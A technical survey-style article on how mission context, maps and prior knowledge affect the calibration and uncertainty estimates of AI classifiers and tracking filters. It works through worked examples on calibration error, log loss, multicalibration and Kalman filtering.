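# Mission context and prior knowledge in AI uncertainty estimates

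## What mission context is and how uncertainty estimates are judged

Many AI systems attach confidence estimates to their outputs. An image classifier gives each possible label a probability, and a tracking system gives a position with an error range. People and other software act on these figures, for instance by passing doubtful cases to a human, so errors in them have consequences. Most systems derive their confidence from sensor readings and patterns learned in training. Engineers can also supply outside knowledge, such as a map, a route plan, a physical law or a stated rule. Researchers can measure whether this knowledge makes the estimates more trustworthy, but the answer depends on the measure they choose.

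### The supply-convoy scenario

*Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018) works through an invented peacekeeping example. A commander has to get medical supplies across a city that two factions share. Route A crosses one faction's territory, Route C crosses the other's, and Route B follows the border past a marketplace. A neural network classifies activity in camera footage of the marketplace as normal or violent. The commander also has daily attendance figures for each faction's civic centre, which tend to be high when that faction is hostile. A Bayesian network, which links such variables through conditional probabilities, turns the observations into an estimate for each route. Its probabilities come from 100 days of records.

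Each estimate consists of three numbers that sum to one: a belief that the route is safe, a belief that it is dangerous, and an uncertainty that stands for missing evidence. If the records hold $n_x$ cases of outcome $x$, and there are $K$ possible outcomes, then

$$b_x = \frac{n_x}{s}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{s}, \qquad s = K + \sum_x n_x .$$

Before the day's observations arrive, Route A has 80 safe days and 20 dangerous ones, so $s$ is 102, the beliefs are 0.78 and 0.20, and the uncertainty is 0.02.

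Suppose attendance is normal at both centres. The estimates then depend on the camera network as follows (safe / dangerous / uncertain):

| Route | Network confident of normal activity | No evidence for either class | Network confident of violent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.88 / 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.66 / 0.15 / 0.19 |
| Route B | 0.91 / 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.02 / 0.50 / 0.48 |
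| Route C | 0.54 / 0.37 / 0.09 | 0.55 / 0.36 / 0.09 | 0.54 / 0.37 / 0.09 |

In the story, the network finds no evidence for either class, and Route B's uncertainty rises from 0.02 to 0.13. The software traces the rise to the camera. The commander's staff watch the footage and see people dancing in unison, which was not in the network's training data. Local experts then explain that two tribes perform this dance before they attack a common enemy. The commander sends the truck with heavy armed support on the ground and in the air.

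The experts left the footage and the network unchanged but added a fact that no sensor had recorded, which made the situation look worse. Without that fact, Route B still had a belief in safety of 0.79. If the commander had entered the dance as violent activity, the closest option in the model, Route B would have shown a 0.50 belief in danger and an uncertainty of 0.48, because the records contain almost no violence on days of normal attendance. So correct knowledge can rightly make a system less certain. However, the example is a demonstration on paper, and the decisive knowledge went to a human rather than to the software.

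### What counts as context

Mission context, or context for short, is knowledge about the task or surroundings that someone explicitly gives a system, beyond its sensor readings and training examples. This definition is close to the one in the survey *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), which defines prior knowledge as knowledge that exists beforehand, is separate from the data and enters the learning process explicitly. *Context-based Information Fusion* (Snidaro, 2015) includes physical constraints of the scene and operating rules known in advance as forms of context.

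The same subject can reach a system by several roads, and only an explicit statement makes it context:

| Subject | Context | Sensor input | Training label | Learned representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road layout | A road map loaded before the drive | The camera's view of the road | Pixels that an annotator marked "road" | Internal features that respond to kerbs and lane lines |
| An aircraft's path | The flight plan | Radar returns | The recorded track that a prediction should match | Features that separate turns from straight flight |
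| A car's speed | The speed limit | The wheel-speed reading | The speed recorded some seconds later | Features typical of fast traffic |
| Weather | A weather report | The car's own rain sensor | A "wet road" tag on an image | Features that respond to spray and glare |

A learned representation is the set of internal features that a neural network forms from its training data. It may well contain the layout of a city if the training images came from there. But nobody can check its date or replace it with a newer edition, the way they could with a map.

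The weather report is a borderline case, since it is based on someone else's sensors. It counts as context here because the car receives it as a statement from outside, with its own age and error. The other items also give different kinds of information. A map describes what is there, a flight plan what a pilot intends to do, and a speed limit what drivers should do. A system that treats all of them as fact will underestimate its uncertainty when a driver speeds.

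### Noise, ignorance and unfamiliar inputs

Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, split the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise and from information lost in measurement. For example, a photograph may be too coarse to tell a forest from a settlement. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example because training covered too few cases. Better data or a better model can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more training on the same kind of measurement does not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

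A single probability doesn't show whether a network found balanced evidence or none. Suppose, in the notation of the convoy example, that the network finds evidence in one crowd scene worth 50 training cases for "normal" and 50 for "violent". Both beliefs are then 0.49 and the uncertainty is 0.02. In a second scene it finds no evidence, so both beliefs are zero and the uncertainty is 1. Splitting the uncertainty equally between the two classes gives "violent" a probability of 50% in both scenes, but only the second needs a human to look at the footage.

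Bayesian statistics handles ignorance with a prior, a distribution that states what one believes before seeing the data, and a posterior, which states what one believes afterwards. For a network with weights $\theta$ and training data $D$,

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta .$$

The second formula averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. In the integral, the first factor represents aleatoric uncertainty and the second represents epistemic uncertainty. In the convoy model, a simple example of the update, a uniform prior gives an expected 50% chance of a safe trip on Route A, and 80 safe days in 100 raise it to 81/102, or 79%. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real network. Gawlikowski and colleagues list the choice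 of a meaningful prior among the open problems.

Uncertainty is hardest to estimate for out-of-distribution inputs, those drawn from conditions unlike the training data. Gawlikowski and colleagues explain that a network trained to tell cats from dogs is unlikely to label a picture of a bird 50% cat and 50% dog. The bird's features may fit "cat" badly and "dog" worse, and the network then puts most of the probability on "cat". With a common type of network, confidence grows as the input moves further from the training data. Training several networks and measuring their disagreement helps, but not when all of them favour the same wrong class. Language models have a related weakness. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of military decisions, found that models deprived of situational context did not systematically become cautious or ask for clarification.

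The camera network in the convoy scenario was meant to solve this problem. It uses evidential deep learning, a method in which the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, with zero evidence for scenes unlike any in training. But Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that a wide class of these methods fits the network to a target that does not depend on the number of training examples, so the epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited data. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, likewise call it a relative rather than absolute measure. Shen and colleagues conclude that the methods work as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs. That would be enough reason for the commander's staff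 to check the footage, but it would not justify using the figure in the route calculation as if it counted relevant cases.

### Calibration, sharpness and log-likelihood

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p .$$

Of all predictions made with 70% confidence, 30% should turn out wrong. The usual summary for classifiers is the expected calibration error (ECE), the main measure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

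$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a mean confidence of 0.90, and 80% of them are right. The other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.60, and 65% of them are right. The classifier's ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Large networks have a reputation for overconfidence, and the survey by Gawlikowski and colleagues cites several studies in which deeper networks were more overconfident than shallow ones. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated. Learned representations alone can therefore be a strong baseline, at least on familiar images.

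A forecast can also be well calibrated but useless. A program that reported "80% safe" for Route A every morning would have an ECE of about zero if the route were safe four days in five, but it would never help anyone choose a day. It lacks sharpness, the narrowness or decisiveness of a forecast. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. In its main example, each day has a state $\mu$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an outcome, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. One forecaster observes $\mu$ and issues $N(\mu, 1)$. Another has only long-run records and issues $N(0, 2)$ every day. For a normal forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$, the central 90% interval is $3.29\,\sigma$ wide, so the informed forecaster's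 intervals measure 3.29 and the other's 4.65. Both contain the outcome on 90% of days. Knowing $\mu$ plays the role here that good context should play, but a test of calibration alone would miss its value.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) registers both properties. It penalises a forecast by how little probability it gave to what happened:

$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat{p}(y_i \mid x_i) .$$

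A lower NLL is better, and researchers often report the average per case. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A forecast scores 0.22 nats if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 80%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. In the weather example, the informed forecaster averages 1.42 nats and the other 1.77. NLL is a strictly proper score, so a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating the true distribution. However, NLL alone can't show whether a gain came from better calibration or greater sharpness, and a few very poor predictions can dominate the average.

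### Coverage and tracking errors

For positions, speeds and other continuous quantities, the simplest check is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{c}{n},$$

where $c$ of $n$ true values lie inside. If a tracker states 90% intervals for 200 positions and 150 of the true positions lie inside, coverage is 75% and the tracker is overconfident. An interval wide enough to hold everything scores 100%, so coverage means little without the average width beside it.

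Engineers who build Kalman filters have their own measure. A Kalman filter tracks a state by alternating a prediction from a motion model with a correction from a measurement, and it carries a covariance matrix $P$, its own estimate of its error, throughout. The normalized estimation error squared (NEES) divides the actual squared error by that estimate:

$$\text{NEES} = e^{\top} P^{-1} e ,$$

where $e$ is the difference between the estimated and the true state. On average it should equal the number of dimensions of the state, and higher values indicate overconfidence. Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026), in *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, give the example of a robot on a line whose estimate is off by 2 cm. If it reports a variance of 4 cm², NEES is 1, as it should be. If it reports 4 mm², NEES is 100. The position error is 2 cm either way, while the NLL goes from 2.1 nats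 to 49.

*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports a simulated drone tracker with a four-dimensional state whose normalized estimation error squared (NEES) averaged 23.29, compared with an expected value of 4. The tracker's covariance was roughly six times too small, and no single setting of the assumed measurement noise could correct it.

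A filter can have a correct NEES and still report the wrong covariance. Rønning and colleagues prove that NEES tests the overall size of the covariance and ignores its shape. Suppose a vehicle's errors have variance 9 along the road and 1 across it, and the filter reports 5 for both. The expected NEES is 9/5 + 1/5 = 2, the correct value for two dimensions, even though the filter is overconfident along the road and underconfident across it.

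Rønning and colleagues also tested four current filters that locate a moving platform by laser scanner, three of which also use a motion sensor. On 12 outdoor tracks in feature-rich surroundings, those three typically erred by less than 0.3 metres. But for all four filters, the regions that should have contained the true position 90% of the time almost never did. The filters treat several thousand laser points per scan as independent evidence, although a calibration fault or a drifting map displaces all the points together. One filter's settings imply a precision of 0.7 mm on a track where its real error was about 6 cm. The filters also assume that the map they match each scan against is exact, and Rønning and colleagues attribute the missing uncertainty to this assumption.

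### A low calibration error on a nearly blank image

In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, a workshop paper from August 2026, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues presented a case in which calibration error was misleading. They tested two networks from a search-and-rescue robot on simulated images of a disaster arena and on photographs of a physical version of the same arena. One is a segmentation network, which assigns a class such as grass or wood to each pixel. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.448 on the simulated images to 0.035 on the real ones.

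The network leaves a pixel blank when its confidence falls below a threshold, and the ECE calculation skips blank pixels, so this result alone doesn't show that the network copes better with real images than with simulated ones. It labelled 6.0% of pixels in the simulated images and 1.0% in the real ones. The few pixels left to score in the real images were easy, and the network got 98.5% of them right with confidence close to 1. A robot relying on it would have had no terrain information for 99% of the scene, and neither the accuracy nor the ECE would have shown this. Argüello Ron and colleagues therefore want the share of labelled pixels reported alongside accuracy and ECE.

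Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method, made the segmentation network's calibration worse. The method divides a network's raw scores by one constant, fitted on held-out data, to soften or sharpen its confidence. With a constant fitted on simulated images, the segmentation network's ECE on real images rose from 0.035 to 0.642. Since 98.5% of the scored pixels were still right, average confidence must have dropped to about 34%. The same method helped the other network, a terrain classifier that has to label every patch it receives, lowering its ECE on real images from 0.403 to 0.067.

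The terrain classifier instead had trouble with coverage, the rate at which a predicted set of labels contains the true one. Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set, using held-out data to make the sets large enough to reach a chosen coverage. The standard form returned all five classes for every patch, which gives 100% coverage but no information. The classifier put nearly all its probability on one class so often that the method could not set a useful cut-off. A variant that adjusts as true labels come in reached 90.7% coverage against a 90% target, with an average of 3.5 classes per set. These results come from a single arena, with 52 simulated and 72 real test images, so the exact figures may not carry over to other sites.

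## Why added knowledge should help, and what the argument assumes

The case for supplying context rests on a result from information theory. A forecaster who has extra information, and knows how it bears on the outcome, scores at least as well on average as one without it. This holds exactly for an ideal forecaster. Real systems learn their probabilities from limited data and sometimes receive wrong context, so added context can help them less or even make their forecasts worse.

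### The information argument

Let $X$ be the sensor input, $C$ the context and $Y$ the outcome. If the true probabilities are $p$ and a forecaster states $q$, the expected log loss (the NLL averaged per case) is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y \mid X)] = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid X)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the forecaster has seen the input. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is a penalty for wrong probabilities. It is zero if $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. The best possible score is therefore $H(Y \mid X)$ without context and $H(Y \mid X, C)$ with it, and the difference is the conditional mutual information:

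$$H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C) = I(Y; C \mid X) \ge 0 .$$

It is zero only if the context never changes the probabilities once the input is known.

In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) asked which scores measure the value of extra information consistently. They required that merging outcomes the information cannot tell apart must not increase its measured value. For three or more possible outcomes, they proved that the only measure that qualifies, up to a constant factor, is mutual information, which is the measure that log loss produces. With two outcomes, such as "lorry" and "not a lorry", other measures also qualify, including the one that the Brier score produces.

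The argument assumes that the context contains information the input lacks, that the system has the true probabilities given both, and that the context is correct when the system uses it.

### Lorries in two areas

Suppose an aerial camera picks up blurred shapes that all look alike. Half of the shapes come from area A, where 80% are lorries, and half from area B, where 40% are. Without an area label, the best forecast is 60% for every shape, and it is calibrated because 60% of all the shapes are lorries. With the label, the best forecasts are 80% in area A and 40% in area B, and these are calibrated too. The label reduces the expected log loss by 0.086 nats per shape, from 0.673 to 0.587.

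The Brier score shows where such a gain comes from. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability $F$ and the outcome $Y$, which is 1 for a lorry and 0 for anything else. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) credits Murphy (1973) with splitting it into three parts, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) writes in terms of variances:

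$$\mathbb{E}[(F-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid F])}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(F-\mathbb{E}[Y \mid F])^2\bigr]}_{\text{miscalibration}} .$$

Uncertainty depends only on how common lorries are. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different observed frequencies. For a calibrated forecaster, resolution equals the variance of the forecasts, so it measures their sharpness. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score, including log loss, splits in the same way.

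| Situation | Forecasts | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix, no label | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Even mix, correct label | 80% / 40% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| All from area B, no label | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| All from area B, correct label | 40% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Even mix, label wrong 25% of the time, trusted fully | 80% / 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
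| Even mix, label wrong 25% of the time, error rate allowed for | 70% / 50% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.23 |

On the even mix, the correct label improves the score by 0.04, entirely through better resolution. When every shape comes from area B, the context-free forecast is 20 percentage points too high, so the label again improves the score by 0.04, this time entirely through better calibration. A team that tested only on the even mix would see no gain in calibration until the drone had moved.

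### Context that the input already contains

In the lorry example, the area can't be inferred from the image. Often, though, the context can be inferred from the input, or is irrelevant to the answer. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that diagnoses diseases from magnetic resonance images and should work slightly differently for each brand of scanner. If the network can infer the brand from the edges of an image, naming the brand adds no information.

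Müller and colleagues turned this into tests that engineers can run before they build anything. The context they study is a set of other unlabelled inputs from the same source, such as images from the same scanner. They proved that this context can help only if a single input is not enough to identify its source and knowing the source helps predict the answer even when the input is known. To check this, they also trained a network that receives the name of the source directly.

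Two image collections failed the tests for different reasons. In PACS, which contains pictures in several styles, one picture was enough to identify the style almost perfectly. In OfficeHome, one picture was often not enough to identify the source, but knowing the source did not improve the predictions. The context-aware networks did no better than ordinary ones on either collection.

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the probabilities for any given input stay the same. By the same reasoning, an ideal forecaster needs no context for this kind of shift, because it already has the right probabilities for each input. The move to area B is different, because the same blurred shape now has a 40% chance of being a lorry instead of 60%.

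Context does help in identifying wildlife from photographs. *RANGE* (2025) describes an image classifier that correctly identified 66.1% of photographs in a collection of 8,142 species. Adding the place where each photograph was taken raised accuracy with every location model tested. However, the experiment measured accuracy, not calibration.

### Probabilities that the system has to learn

A real system has to estimate how context affects the outcome. If $D_X$ is its KL penalty without context and $D_{X,C}$ its penalty with context, the actual gain is

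$$I(Y; C \mid X) + D_X - D_{X,C} ,$$

which can be negative. *From Association to Decision Value* (2026), which uses the information identity to choose training data for robots, warns that it is not a theorem about models learned from finite data.

The lorry example shows roughly how much data separate estimates need. Suppose there are $K$ equally common areas, half like A and half like B, and the system estimates each area's lorry rate by counting lorries among $n$ past records in total. Random error in these counts adds about $0.20K/n$ to the Brier score, whereas a single count over all areas adds only $0.24/n$. Knowing the area lowers the score by 0.04, so separate counts give better estimates once there are about five records per area. That means very few records for two areas, but about 500 for a hundred. Real context has many more possible values, which is one reason the value of a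 good prior depends on the size of the training set.

When a forecaster doesn't know what the context implies, ignoring it can be better than using it. Grünwald (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, compares this to doctors disregarding a patient's address even though it may be relevant. Suppose a forecaster knows that 60% of shapes are lorries and that the two areas are equally common, but has no figures for either area. The rate in area A could then be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Conditioning on the area replaces a single estimate of 60% with that whole range, an effect called dilation. Forecasting 60% for every shape guarantees an average Brier score of 0.24 whatever the true rates are, and no other rule can guarantee a lower (better) score. Grünwald also shows that in certain tasks with small samples, a Bayesian forecaster with a non-informative prior predicts worse than one who ignores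 the extra information.

Limited models can also gain more from context than the ideal argument implies. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) measures information by how much it helps the best predictor within a restricted family. The family must include predictors that ignore the extra information, so the best predictor never does worse with it, although training may fail to find that predictor. By this measure, stating a fact can help even if the input already determines it. For example, a small network may be unable to identify the scanner brand from faint traces in an image but can use the brand's name if given it.

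Unfamiliar context is harder to use, because a system can receive a true statement without having learned what it implies. Müller and colleagues trained models to predict bicycle rentals from weather data for every season except winter. In the familiar seasons, context reduced the mean squared error from 2.21 to 2.09. In winter, the error was 6.08 without context and 5.7 with it, a difference within the variation between runs. Both models had to extrapolate, and context identifying the season as new could not replace winter data.

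How context enters the network also matters. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) compares agents that learn to predict their surroundings in simulated control tasks, such as balancing poles of different lengths. Agents given the physical settings mostly did better in unseen conditions than agents without them. But in some extrapolation tests, simply appending the settings to the observations did worse than leaving them out.

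### Labels that are sometimes wrong

If the area label is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, regardless of the area, a forecaster who trusts it fully has an expected Brier score of

$$0.20 + 0.16\,e .$$

One who knows the error rate and adjusts for it scores

$$0.24 - 0.04\,(1-2e)^2 .$$

With 10% of labels wrong, a forecaster who fully trusts them scores 0.216 and one who adjusts for the errors scores 0.214, so full trust does very little harm. With 25% wrong, the scores are 0.24 and 0.23. Full trust is then no better than having no label, while adjusting keeps a quarter of the original gain. With 50% wrong, the label carries no information. Full trust scores 0.28, and the adjusted forecast returns to 60%, with a score of 0.24. Log loss penalizes the confident 80% forecasts more heavily, so at a 25% error rate full trust scores 0.676 nats, slightly worse than the 0.673 from having no label.

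So context doesn't need to be perfect, as long as the system has an accurate estimate of how reliable that context is. This estimate can also go out of date. The adjusted forecasts of 70% and 50% assume an even mix of areas. If all the shapes come from area B and a quarter of the labels are still wrong, these forecasts score 0.27, hardly better than the context-free forecast's 0.28. The forecaster would have to keep its estimates of both the mix and the error rate up to date. Wrong priors cause a similar problem and can affect every prediction at once.

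### Calibration within groups

The context-free forecaster fails in area B because its errors in the two areas cancel on the even mix. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that rules this out: the forecasts must be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, define it through the deviation

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(X)\,g(f(X))\,(Y-f(X))\bigr]\,\bigr| \le \alpha\,\tau_h(f) ,$$

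where $f(X)$ is the forecast, $h(X)$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and $g$ does the same for a range of forecast values. The condition has to hold for every group and every range, with $\alpha$ as the tolerance and $\tau_h$ a scale for each group. Here $X$ includes any context that the system receives. For the 60% forecast, the average in area A is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.10, and in area B it is −0.10. The sum is zero, so the forecaster passes the ordinary calibration test and fails this one.

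A forecaster who is calibrated in both areas remains calibrated in any mixture of them, as long as the rates within each area stay the same. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) notes that overall calibration alone guarantees nothing once the weights of the groups change. Calibration in the first two areas wouldn't help in a third where only 10% of the shapes are lorries. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the idea to broader shifts, though so far only for regression.

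*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proved that multicalibration is achievable for any collection of large groups, with little added complexity. Tax and colleagues made it practical at Meta. Engineers there name the features that matter, such as a user's age and country, without having to define the groups. The software then trains decision trees on those features and the existing forecast to correct the forecast's errors. Since a correction for one group can introduce errors for another, the software repeats the process until the loss on held-out data stops falling.

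Across more than 120 models at Meta, the method improved log loss in 88.7% and ECE in 86.0%. In 24 of 27 live comparisons, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard correction that ignores group membership. This is good evidence that calibrating by context helps on ordinary web traffic, where data are plentiful, but the results don't cover unfamiliar conditions. Some models also leave little room for improvement. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports a case in which ordinary training had already achieved low multicalibration error.

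None of this helps if the area label is missing. The forecaster then averages over cases it cannot tell apart, and the resulting error, called the grouping loss, is 0.04 in the lorry example. *Beyond calibration* (2022) shows that a classifier can have this loss even with perfect calibration and the best possible accuracy. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) adds that the loss can be bounded from below but is difficult to bound from above. So a team with a well-calibrated model can't easily prove that more context would be useless.

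### The case for learned representations alone

Large networks train on so much data that their internal features may already contain the relevant context. Satellite images provide the clearest test. In *Fine-tune Smarter, Not Harder*, Marti Escofet, Blumenstiel and colleagues (2025) adapted large pretrained models to tasks such as mapping floods and wildfire scars. Adding the time and place of each image changed the average overlap between the predicted and true areas by less than 0.4 percentage points. Even in a model that had never received locations, the internal features clustered by region. Marti Escofet and colleagues recommend leaving this metadata out and suggest that the models infer time and place from the images.

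Their experiment measured only overlap, not confidence, and tested the metadata only on regions in the fine-tuning data. In regions absent from that data, average overlap fell by 7 to 8 points across the models and methods they compared. Features that separate regions did not prevent that drop, though the experiment doesn't show whether stated locations would have done better.

A network can also infer context from the data it receives during use. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, trained models to use unlabelled examples as they arrive from a new environment, which significantly improved predictions there. In the lorry example, surrounding images of farmland or warehouses might reveal the area without a label. Supplying context labels during training can weaken this ability. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025)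 reports that, in experiments with artificial grammars, models trained with descriptive labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the hidden context from short prompts, but did about as well on long prompts.

But a model can infer only so much from its input. *Where on Earth?* (October 2025) tested 13 vision-language models on locating photographs, with web search available. The best averaged 56.32%, and scores varied widely between regions. Newer models may well do better, but no model can work out a location from an image that contains no clues to it. The drone's navigation system would supply the location directly.

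### Pretraining, scale and calibration under shift

Pretraining seems to improve calibration in unfamiliar conditions. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospitals' scanners and new geographic regions. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. A further test indicated that the gain came from pretraining, not model size. Including a few unrelated pictures of textures in the calibration step also helped single models under shift, but often worsened their calibration on familiar data.

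Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a less reassuring reason why some recent image classifiers stay well calibrated under shift. These models are underconfident on familiar images, and shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the underconfidence. On familiar images, one recent model was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older model with 81.8% accuracy had an ECE of 0.038. On a newly collected version of the test set, the recent models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Recalibrating the recent models on familiar data removed the underconfidence, but could leave them worse calibrated under severe shift than without recalibration. The pattern did not appear in four sets of biomedical images, where the type of network mattered more than its generation.

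Pretraining on the right subject does not guarantee good calibration either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures, training only a small classifier on top of each fixed encoder. On two data sets where every encoder received the same colour channels, those pretrained on Earth imagery had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.023 on clean images, and those pretrained on everyday photographs 0.024. Under moderate simulated cloud, ECE rose to 0.44 for the encoders pretrained on Earth imagery and 0.25 for those pretrained on everyday photographs.

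Lehmann and colleagues suggest that pretraining on Earth imagery makes the features too rigid, which would explain why confidence stayed high while accuracy collapsed. Clouds changed these features less than those of the other encoders, but they acknowledge that this is a correlation. Temperature scaling and ensembles did not solve the problem, and the encoders' calibration ranking on clean images barely predicted their ranking under cloud. These results don't contradict those of Roschewitz and colleagues, who compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch and adapted the whole network to each task. They show that good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence that a learned representation can replace context elsewhere.

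Forecasting models for time series look better. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that five large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than two strong baselines and did not generally tend to be overconfident. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that such conclusions can depend on how far ahead the models forecast and how researchers average the results.

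For language models, greater scale has brought little improvement in calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested whether a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers matches how often they are right. Models were well calibrated after pretraining, even with a billion parameters or fewer, but training them to follow instructions or letting them reason before answering could break this calibration. In longer generated text, errors accumulate. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) estimates that cutting the resulting miscalibration by a factor of ten would take ten billion times as much training data.

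## Maps and terrain in target tracking and sensor fusion

A tracking filter uses explicit formulas to compute a variance along with each position, so we can calculate how a road map or depth chart affects the stated uncertainty as well as the position. Correct context improves both. If the context is wrong, the filter can report a small variance while its error is large, and the usual consistency check may not detect this.

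### Predicting and correcting

In a Kalman filter, the state $x$ may hold a target's position and speed, with $P$ as its covariance matrix. In the prediction step, the filter moves the state forward with a motion model $F$ and adds process noise $Q$ for whatever the model leaves out, such as braking:

$$x^- = F x, \qquad P^- = F P F^\top + Q .$$

In the correction step, it compares the prediction with a measurement $z$, whose noise has covariance $R$. The matrix $H$ picks out the part of the state that the sensor measures:

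$$S = H P^- H^\top + R, \qquad K = P^- H^\top S^{-1},$$

$$x = x^- + K\,(z - H x^-), \qquad P = (I - K H)\,P^- .$$

The difference $z - Hx^-$ is the innovation, $S$ is its expected variance, and the gain $K$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement.

Suppose a car drives along a straight road at a steady 10 m/s, and the filter estimates its position as 100 m with a variance of 16. One second later, the predicted position is 110 m, and process noise of 9 raises the variance to 25. A sensor with a variance of 100 then reads 120 m. The gain is 25/125 = 0.2, so the new estimate is 112 m, with a variance of 20.

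The reading of 120 m does not appear in the formula for $P$. If the sensor had read 500 m, the filter would still have computed a variance of 20. So the uncertainty a Kalman filter calculates depends on its assumptions, not on how well they fit the latest data. Context affects the uncertainty by changing those assumptions, and a wrong map does not by itself increase the variance.

### Five categories of context

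Blasch, Herrero and colleagues (2013), in *Overview of contextual tracking approaches in information fusion*, describe five categories of context that support target tracking. Each can enter a tracker at a different point:

| Category | Example | Possible point of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge from a user | An analyst points out the vehicle that matters | Choice of targets and motion models |
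| Effects of the environment on the sensor | Fog in front of a camera | Measurement noise or detection probability |
| Known distribution of entities | The locations of vehicle depots | Starting probabilities for new tracks |
| Historical traffic behaviour | Most lorries turn left at a certain junction | Switching probabilities between motion models |
| Road information | A digital road map | Motion model, extra measurement or constraint |

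Context can also help a tracker decide which measurement belongs to which target. According to Snidaro's survey, some trackers use road maps to discard unlikely pairings, and football trackers can use the fixed number of players. The survey found that most designers had built context into a single function for a single application, and it found no systematic treatment of how reliable the context was or how much uncertainty it introduced.

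### Terrain and routes in the motion model

A vehicle on a road can speed up or brake, but it can't move far sideways. Suppose each radar scan without a detection adds an independent error of 5 m along the road and 0.5 m across it. If a hill hides the vehicle for ten scans, the added standard deviation is 16 m along the road and 1.6 m across. Without a road map, the filter would have to allow 16 m in both directions, so the map makes the search area ten times smaller. But if the vehicle has turned onto a field track, it will probably be outside the search area.

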